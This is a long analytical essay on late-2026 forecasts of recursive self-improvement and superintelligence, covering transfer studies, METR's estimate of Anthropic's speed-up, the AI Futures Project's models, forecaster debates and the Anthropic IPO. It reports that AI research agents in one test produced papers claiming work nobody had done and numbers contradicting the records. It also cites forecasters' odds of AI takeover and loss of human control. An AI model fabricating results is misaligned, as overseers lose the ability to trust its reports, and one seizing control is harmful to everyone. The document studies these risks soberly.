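Patel's case would be stronger if training a model on tasks that can be checked automatically also made it good at work that can't be. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* with a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They kept the learning procedure and the number of prompts (5,000) the same in each run, but varied the prompts themselves and the source of the reward. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For open-ended chat, a second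 model, trained on people's preferences, scored the whole reply.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, scored by the preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

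The first two columns show the percentage of problems solved. The last two show the percentage of comparisons the model won against a fixed rival, as judged by another language model.

Training on mathematics helped with coding as much as any other training did, although the mathematics problems contained almost no programming. It helped less with open-ended replies, producing 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Chat training produced 93% of mathematics training's gain on MATH500, without the model being shown any correct answers.

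More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, a model trained on 46 times as many questions with checked answers, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on only 5,000 mathematics problems. Most of the improvement in mathematics came within the first 1,000 prompts, while open-ended replies kept improving as Yin and colleagues added more chat data.

The experiment may overstate how well gains carry over. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so any training that taught it to answer requests properly would have raised its very low starting scores. A single chat reply is also much easier to judge than a month of editing. On the other hand, a four-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to the largest models, which know far more about every field before this kind of training begins.

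Other experiments are consistent with this. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that practice on some tasks of one type, such as one kind of puzzle, consistently improved performance on other tasks of the same type. *RLPR* (2025) extended the training method to fields without an automatic checker, by rewarding a model for reasoning that makes it assign a higher probability to a reference answer. A person still has to supply that answer, and for a question like which of two podcast openings would keep more listeners, nobody has one until the episode is out.

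### Practice data from other fields

Tadepalli objects that people have drawn conclusions about superintelligence from evidence about AI research alone. He is criticizing *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier for both an SAR (an AI that can take over AI research) and a TED-AI (one that matches top experts at virtually everything). METR's report was the biggest single reason for both changes. But METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, so its report contains no evidence about whether an SAR could learn medicine or management.

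Splitting the forecast into two steps illustrates his point. Suppose somebody thinks an SAR would have a 60% chance of leading to a TED-AI soon afterwards, and METR's report raises their probability of an SAR by some date from 20% to 60%. Their probability of both rises from 12% to 36%. For somebody who makes the same update but gives the second step only a 10% chance, it rises from 2% to 6%. Both have taken the report seriously, but they still disagree about how likely an SAR is to lead soon to a TED-AI.

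Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck at less well-defined tasks is "generally plausible" but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes its translation from skill at AI research to general skill as "very rough". The model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its makers, guessed that modelling data properly would make its forecast dates a bit later.

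Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) gives a much fuller argument that a lack of suitable data would delay this step. Reed thinks models get good at what they can practise, and for most work they have nothing to practise on. The public record of programming consists of programs, so a model predicting them is already doing the job. The public record of most other work consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He points out that Claude can write convincingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

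Automated researchers could look for methods that learn from less data. Reed replies that even a large gain in efficiency doesn't help where there is no relevant data. This seems too strong, because a newly hired editor also starts with no data about a podcast's audience and learns from a few months of feedback. An AI that learned on the job as well as the editor does wouldn't need that data in advance.

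Reed doubts that researchers shut inside a data centre could invent such a learner, because they would need varied real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. Patel's unfamiliar video games are meant to supply that variety, but it isn't clear that they would. A system could become excellent at learning new games, which give quick and accurate feedback, and still be poor at learning jobs where feedback is slow and sometimes misleading.

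Simulated practice has a similar weakness. According to Reed, the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding benchmark. He also argues, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets produce information about what people want through the choices they make. Some of the data a business needs therefore doesn't exist until the business tries something, and no simulator can supply it beforehand, however intelligent it is.

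The missing data could still be produced. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, which describes one engineer spending a week to fix one failure of a leading model. At that rate, a thousand engineers could fix about 50,000 failures a year. The work is tedious but well within the AI industry's means, and invertedpassion reports that AI agents can now speed it up, starting with the interview of the human expert.

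AI can speed up an engineer's work, but it can't make a patient's five-year outcome arrive sooner, so the delay would vary a lot from field to field. AI might master video editing quite early, because an editor finds out within days whether viewers stopped watching. Judging whether a drug is safe in the long term, or whether a chief executive's strategy was sound, takes years. Patel's definition of superintelligence covers every field, so the fields with the slowest feedback would determine when it arrives.

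Reed says Patel had made a version of this argument himself when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed". Reed does expect superintelligence, but he expects it to come from selling AI to many kinds of business and learning from the results, which could easily take longer than the one or two years that Patel's dates allow.

### Faster engineering or different models

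Lambert agrees with Patel more than his title suggests. He thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the choice of designs and data for current kinds of model. Much of the engineering can be measured exactly, for example in tokens processed per chip per second or the cost of producing an answer. He says companies already cut the cost of serving a model by 10% to 30% after announcing its price, and he expects agents to bring the whole process close to the hardware's limits.

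He doubts that this would fundamentally change the models. A company would have much cheaper versions of today's systems, which would be superhuman at mathematics and coding but perhaps not at anything else that earns much money.

The obvious answer is that improvements of the same kind have repeatedly added up to what looked like a change in kind. Today's language models still use the transformer, as GPT-3 did, but GPT-3 could not have found a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. Cheaper models also let more agents work for longer on one problem, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Lambert partly accepts this. He expects models to connect findings across small communities in biology and chemistry that rarely talk to one another, but he isn't sure whether this will begin a new era of discovery or only speed up the present one.

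But the history since 2020 also supports him. After six years of very fast progress, models still can't learn a job the way a new employee does, the weakness Patel complained about in 2025. If that ability comes gradually with scale and better training, another jump of the same size might be enough. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, the automated researchers would have to come up with it, and faster experiments would help only once they had something worth testing.

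### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use only easily checked tasks.

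Their own evidence comes from a test that Kapoor's group calls shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an AI system the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, then asked the papers' human authors to review what it wrote. According to Nature's report on the experiment (2026), the system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each paper. The tasks were to control a chatbot's personality precisely and to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network.

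The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, wrote a decent literature review and caught its own fabrications. Its judgement was much worse. It committed to a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and left a lot of its time and computing power unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports scores of 2 for the personality paper and 1 for the other, on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the system had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few from inside the network without success.

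Two papers are very little evidence. People the researchers had surveyed gave the papers a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept, so the failure wasn't much of a surprise. Some experts told Nature that a stricter set-up around the model would fix part of the problem, and newer models have since come out.

However, a larger test in October had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished direction for following up their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or reported numbers that contradicted the records.

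Patel could reply that an AI company needs its system to produce better models, which it can measure, rather than good papers. That fairly answers the complaints about prose, but Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measured models directly and still found a large shortfall. They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the published technique, and their best attempt achieved 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A single technique can't establish much about research in general, but the result is awkward for Patel because the agents fell short even with a clear score to aim for.

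These tests show a gap at one moment, and it could widen even while both sides improve. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with later models, which will make it clearer whether the gap is growing. If it persists in AI research itself, the forecast has a problem before its last step, because the system wouldn't yet match the best human researchers.

### Being able to do a job and being put to use in it

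Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. AI might design drugs very quickly, for example, but testing them on patients takes years, partly because of regulation and the need for safety. They think testing could take less time, and want researchers to ask which tests a computer simulation could replace and how regulators could work faster. They also mention self-driving cars, which people resist despite what Kapoor and colleagues call a better safety record than human drivers.

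In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They argued that in work where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention.

Patel's dates concern only what AI will be able to do, so slow adoption would not count against the dates themselves. An AI could be better than any radiologist at reading scans in 2030 even if most hospitals still employed radiologists to read them.

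But if Reed is right about practice, slow adoption would delay AI's ability as well as its use. A hospital that won't let AI treat patients prevents it from learning how its treatments turn out, and the same goes for courts, schools and companies that keep their records private. Reed thinks AI companies might get around reluctant customers by entering industries themselves, one at a time, and running entire businesses. That would give them the data, but they would have to build or buy each business first, and in medicine they would still need patients and a regulator's permission.

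## Other forecasts made in November 2026

Patel's essay came out in a month when many forecasters moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project had published its update three days before. Three days after the essay, Patel (2026) released *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. On 27 November Patel published his debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

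| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Months to a couple of years | None given | Personal judgement |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 | None given | Personal judgement |
| AI Futures Project | SAR: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | 2027 | "likely" | Models, then judgement |
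| AI Futures Project | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Models, then judgement |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | 2027 | Slightly over 50% | Personal odds |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% | Personal odds |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% | Personal odds |
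| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | Personal odds |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Within a year | About one in three | Personal odds |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under | Personal odds |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | None given | Group's estimate |
| Tadepalli | TED-AI | Before 2028 | Not likely | Personal judgement |

If each forecaster's chance per year stays constant until the start of 2030, Christiano's one in three within a year becomes about 72% by then, Kokotajlo's figure at least 64%, the AI Futures Project's 69–94% and Erdil's 28%. On that assumption, all the forecasters here who give a number, except Erdil, seem to consider something like Patel's superintelligence more likely than not by his date.

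The assumption is crude, and Erdil's own odds don't fit it. If an intelligence explosion would also bring full automation, his odds are about 10% a year until 2029 and then only about 4% a year until 2040. This makes sense for someone who thinks AI will either improve itself very soon or advance slowly, with more chips and data.

Christiano's milestone is harder than Patel's in one way, because it requires AI to be much better than people at almost everything, not just equal to the best experts. People would then have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. But his milestone allows for some jobs that AI still does badly, and he thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be this powerful. His forecast could therefore come true before hospitals and law firms have supplied the practice data that Reed considers essential, whereas Patel's requires AI to be good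 in those fields too.

### How the AI Futures Project gets a date from METR's estimate

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They then use the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI takes over AI research:

1. The authors are unsure of many quantities in the model, so they give each one a range of possible values. The computer draws a value from every range and calculates the future that would follow.
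2. It does this many times, which produces a large set of possible futures.
3. The authors keep only the futures in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 in November 2026.
4. They look up when an SAR arrives in each of these futures and take the median.

The median is February 2027, three months after the update. The dates get later when the authors also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the futures that pass the first filter.

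February looks too early for another reason. In the typical future that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But when Kapoor's group tested AI's judgement in research, they found it poor.

The authors also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave later dates:

| Method | When an SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
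| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in software speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

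These six pieces of evidence overlap. The straight-line method for research taste is a simplified version of the full model, and one version of the index method uses the same staff reports as the last row. Some of the methods also leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more of the work, which makes them cautious in that respect.

#### Why METR's report moved the forecast so much

Before November, the group had no direct outside measurement of how much AI was speeding up a leading company, so it based its estimates on coding instead. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

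The original method used METR's time horizon for coding tasks. But nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the trend will get steeper, which changes the forecast date a lot.

In August the authors preferred a second method, based on how many times faster AI makes engineers. They subtracted 1 from this number, because a factor of 1 means AI gives no speedup, and estimated how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if engineers are three times as fast and the remainder doubles every six months (invented numbers), it goes from 2 to 4 to 8 in a year, making engineers nine times as fast. The third method used the companies' revenue.

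METR's result still surprised the authors. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. A surprise that large could mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or some of both.

Filtering the futures treats the speed-up of 1.7 as a fact. If a speed-up this large had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR was ten times as likely to report it if it was real as if it was not, the chance that it is real would be about 29%. The authors would probably reply that the 4% came from a model they no longer trust. That is reasonable, but it gives them less reason to trust the dates the same model produces after filtering. They looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

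#### The assumption that matters most

The date for an SAR depends mainly on whether AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7. If Tadepalli is right that much of the speed-up comes from extra computing power for experiments, AI's contribution is closer to 1.4, and slower futures would pass the filter.

The most important assumption in forecasting a TED-AI is that an SAR quickly leads to AI that is good at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's report has no evidence about this step. Most of the group's methods put an SAR between July and December 2027, so a TED-AI before 2028 would have to follow within about six months, and possibly within weeks. Anyone who gives a TED-AI before 2028 at least a 35% chance must think that an SAR in 2027 has at least a 35% chance of producing one before the year ends. Patel allows about a year for a similar step.

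#### The group's record so far

Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

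Yet Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings could be correct if AI helps with research earlier in its development than the authors had assumed. But the same pattern would appear if METR's estimate were too high.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in one year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds of an SAR before 2029, and by November he and his co-authors all thought one likely in 2027. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a forecast that moves this far in three months could move back.

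Recent forecasting errors give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that advances the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. However, the comparison tested predictions of steady progress, so it doesn't show whether AI can take over AI research.

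### What Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on

Patel had expected a debate, but his guests agreed on much more than he thought they would. Neither considered the gap between 20% and more than 50% very large. They agreed that even the lower figure justifies a serious plan for how AI might transform the world. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

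They disagree mainly about whether better software, without more computing power or real-world data, can produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it can. In the conversation, he put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, so the "around 20%" in Patel's summary is the top of his range.

Kokotajlo thinks that once AI research is fully automated, progress will probably accelerate a great deal. He expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to "melt away relatively quickly". Patel makes much the same assumption, that companies can automate research first and solve learning afterwards. Erdil's doubts are about two of the problems with Patel's argument: how far thinking can replace computing power, and whether AI can become generally capable without new data from the world.

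They also differed over how AI systems will treat people once the systems greatly outnumber and outthink them. One question was how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially.

Their predictions for 2027 should help show whose forecast is closer. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If robots fold laundry in 2027 but people still run the research at AI companies, that would fit Erdil's view better. It wouldn't refute Kokotajlo's, since he gives automated research in 2027 only slightly better than even odds.

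### Why the forecasts are not independent

METR's assessment of one company influenced many of these forecasts. It was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project, and Patel cites it as part of the evidence at the start of his essay. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another prominent reaction to it. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several forecasts would be too early for the same reason, so their agreement does little to rule out that error.

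The forecasters also influence one another. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the Christiano interview had added to his reasons for expecting transformative AI within months rather than years. Treating his change of mind as further support for Christiano's forecast would count part of the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo co-wrote the AI Futures Project's update and also appears in the comparison under his own name.

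Patel also has a direct link to the AI Futures Project through Thomas Larsen, who helped with the essay and is listed as an author of posts on the group's site in July and August 2026. Patel's forecast still differs from the group's, with looser dates that allow several more years for superintelligence. But he and the group probably think about the problem in similar ways, so their agreement that AI research comes first is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection.

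Patel relies on mathematics, so his forecast is somewhat more independent than the dates alone suggest. He could drop METR's estimate and still argue that AI research resembles the problems AI already solves. Erdil and Tadepalli had also seen METR's report and still doubted an early date, so a reader of the report need not accept the group's conclusion.

Mowshowitz's forecast falls between those of the two camps. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had slowed AI down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a great deal, so he wants plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

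### Calls to slow down

Several of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though some of the forecasters want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen, puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's odds of disaster as 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Erdil thinks it is too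 early to pause.

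## How the forecast was received amid talk of an AI bubble

Patel's essay got a lot of attention from people who already follow AI closely, but press coverage seems to have been thin. After a week the essay had 547 likes and 103 comments on Substack, which hosts Patel's newsletter, according to a preview in Smith's post of 20 November. Garicano and Imas's post, which played down the chance of an intelligence explosion, had 65 likes and 13 comments after about the same time. Patel has a large podcast audience, so the difference isn't a sign that readers found him more convincing.

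### Replies to the essay itself

In his recording of 24 November, Patel called many of the objections "quite interesting and compelling". He answered Jim, who doubted the forecast because of experience at work and asked whether Patel had a real job, and Cindy Wu, who doubted the metrics.

Mowshowitz gave Patel's change of mind its own section in his survey of 18 November. He thought the month's shift towards earlier dates was in the right direction but was impatient with the people making it. He asked whether they had really needed METR's staff to tell them to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace. This complaint fits the AI Futures Project better than Patel, who relies more on mathematics.

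In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for Tech Policy Press, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) names Patel as one of the influential observers whose dates moved earlier after METR's report. He quotes Patel as saying that AI as good as the best human researchers is "a couple of months away", but Patel had written that it was a couple of years away and possibly only a couple of months. Salvaggio's readers would therefore think the forecast had failed if no such AI had appeared by early 2027.

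### Wider doubts about self-improvement

Salvaggio mainly objects to the general idea of recursive self-improvement. He accepts that training on checkable answers has made models much better at code and mathematics, but he doesn't think this makes them better at everything else that self-improvement requires. He also expects agents that are copies of one model to converge on the same tasks and ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker until only noise is left.

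Some evidence supports this, since the four agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment soon settled on the same dataset. But people can reduce the problem by splitting up the work, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, and it isn't clear how well AI would split up the work itself.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, had raised a related doubt before Patel's essay came out. He was responding to a chart in the Anthropic post that Patel cites for the share of research that Claude "leads". Narayanan lists several steps that people conflate, none of which guarantees the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

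He cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, customers would build their own software and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes roughly that much of the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether their users are better off.

METR's estimate partly answers this, because it measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving rather than how much code its staff produce. But Narayanan has two further arguments that it doesn't answer:

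- **Work between tasks.** AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects people to keep the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. The highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart was still at 0%, and he doesn't expect a sudden change even at 100%.
- **Productivity without progress.** By most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas. Real progress often becomes clear only in retrospect, so a company could spend years optimising the wrong thing.

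If the work between tasks takes a tenth of researchers' time, automating everything else makes them at most ten times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that would speed up software progress about 3.5 times (10^0.55), far short of the 14 times that Patel's compressed year requires. So a fairly small amount of remaining human work could make the forecast wrong. Narayanan thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because it lets them keep control. He would rather governments regulate research loops with no people in them than limit compute.

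### Anthropic's stock market debut

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, six days after Patel's essay. The company had raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors.

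Anthropic sold its shares for $83 in the IPO. On their first day of trading they opened at over $111, fell below $100 within minutes and then settled at around $97 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). At that price the company was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). These figures imply that Anthropic had sold about 7% of the company. The gain over the IPO price came on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

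Many investors were already worried about a bubble, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Tangermann attributes the unease to how much companies were borrowing and how much they were spending on data centres. He reports that Anthropic, which he calls "nowhere near profitable", lost $42 billion in 2025 even though its revenue grew twelvefold.

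The market then fell further, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #196* that the drop was so large that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang had resigned amid a scandal the week before Anthropic's debut. Tangermann adds that politicians who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. These are reasons to expect less money or more regulation for AI companies, but they have nothing to do with what AI can learn to do, so the fall in share prices is weak evidence against Patel's forecast.

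### Dylan Patel on $10 trillion of spending

Three months earlier, Patel had discussed AI spending with Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel put investment in AI infrastructure at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028 (Patel, 2026, *Dylan Patel*). If spending keeps growing at that rate, it will total about $11 trillion from 2026 to 2030, consistent with the interview's figure of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. The money Anthropic raised in its share sale would cover about one month of the industry's spending in 2026.

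Dylan Patel described the companies' finances much more favorably than Tangermann did. He said that Anthropic had started making a profit in the second quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI might do so in the third. He also said that computing power costs $10–15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Both companies were increasingly funding their growth from revenue, though they were still raising money to grow faster.

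Tangermann wrote in November that Anthropic was still far from profitable, which conflicts with the report of a quarterly profit. The two accounts may be based on different definitions of profit. A $42 billion loss in one year doesn't rule out a profitable quarter in the next, especially when revenue is growing this quickly.

The two Patels also discussed whether AI spending could cause a debt crisis even if AI is a good investment. In that scenario, the big technology companies would borrow so much that interest rates rose for everyone. If rates rose by two percentage points, a government whose debt equals a year of national output would eventually pay an extra 2% of output in interest every year. Countries with large AI industries might cover this from higher tax revenue, while others could go bankrupt. Shares in companies outside AI would also crash.

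In the debt crisis, investors value AI so highly that other borrowers can't compete, whereas in a burst bubble they decide that AI is worth less than they thought and stop paying for it.

### Does talk of an intelligence explosion help sell shares?

Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom" and stresses the word "boom". He describes METR's finding and Anthropic's redactions, then mentions that Anthropic was about to sell shares. The order suggests the objection that people will pay more for a company if they believe its product is about to start improving itself. Anthropic did have a motive to encourage that belief, since a 10% higher offer price would have brought it about $8 billion more. How much the motive matters depends on which evidence comes from the companies and whether anyone else can check it.

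| Evidence Patel uses | Who produced it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's heaviest users run over $7,000 worth of coding agents a day | OpenAI | No |
| Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's research | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled | METR, using Anthropic's data | Only in part |
| AI has solved famous mathematical problems | Mostly OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, where there is a formal proof |
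| Pretraining progress is mostly better data | Patel and Jerry Han | Yes, since the recipes and datasets are public |

The objection is strongest against the first two rows. Salvaggio extends it to the third by saying that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic for access and had to accept redactions to its evidence, though not to its main conclusions about risk. Smith objects more precisely that METR used Anthropic's own index instead of the public one, and that so much of the data is secret that deciding how far to believe the report takes "a lot of guesswork".

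Anthropic's behaviour also doesn't look much like simple promotion. In August it described its speed-up more cautiously than METR thought it should have. If Mowshowitz is right about the redactions, it withheld the strongest evidence of acceleration just before selling shares. It had other reasons for both decisions, because the lower figure kept it below the threshold in its safety policy and the redactions kept useful information from competitors. Its public statements may therefore be biased, but not always towards exaggerating progress.

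Patel also has a financial interest, though a much smaller one. His podcast carries advertising, and one sponsor of the August interview was Grok Bot, made by the AI company xAI. In the advertisement, Patel says it drew up a shortlist of people when he was looking for a new editor. A forecast of imminent superintelligence probably attracts more listeners than a forecast of slow progress, but Patel spent most of 2025 arguing that progress would be slow, with much the same incentives.

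Someone who distrusts everything the companies report about their own research would still have to answer Patel's argument from mathematics.

### How a crash could delay the forecast

In a bubble, investors pay more for companies than their future profits will justify, which can happen even while the technology is improving very quickly. At a value of $1.3 trillion, Anthropic would need annual profits of $65 billion to earn its shareholders 5% a year. It could build an AI that proves great theorems and still earn only half that, perhaps because competition forced it to cut prices. Its customers would then get most of the benefit, and its shareholders would have overpaid. Internet shares also crashed after 2000, even as more people went online.

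Investors could see plenty of technical progress in November. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after American indexes hit a seven-month low.

But a crash could slow that progress by cutting off the money for new chips. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, fourfold from more chips and 2.5-fold from better software, a company that could no longer add chips would progress at about 40% of its usual speed (log 2.5 / log 10). Two years of progress would then take five, which would move the later end of Patel's range for automated AI research from late 2028 to late 2031, after his deadline for superintelligence.

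This calculation assumes software research continues at the same pace, but it might slow down because researchers also need chips for experiments. The interview with Dylan Patel covers how AI companies are moving computing power from customers to research, and a company short of cash would probably have to do the opposite. But AI's help with research could make up for some of the missing chips.

A crash is unlikely to stop the research altogether. The data centres already built would still exist, and stronger companies could buy machines cheaply from weaker ones. If Dylan Patel is right about Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, both companies would be less exposed than they were a year ago, when they relied on investors to cover their losses.

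The effect of a crash on Patel's forecast would depend mostly on its timing. If AI matches the best researchers in early 2027, a crash in 2028 would come after most of his compressed year, but a crash in early 2027 could delay its start by several years.

### Smith and Williams change the question

Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. His post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suggests that this may be the wrong way to think about safety. He starts with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted that such an explosion would happen between 2005 and 2030, which is also Patel's deadline.

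Smith's question has merit. An AI that can break into hospital computers is dangerous whether it took one year to develop or six, and hospitals need protection either way. But speed still matters for anything that takes a long time to prepare. A safety law that takes three years to pass would be ready in time if the progress took six years, but two years late if it took one, as in Patel's forecast.

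Williams writes about a broader group of people who expect superintelligence soon, and he is sympathetic to the sceptics. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and this group predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history. But he knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He thinks the arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual than the group predicts. He thinks the strongest arguments don't dispute the direction of change.

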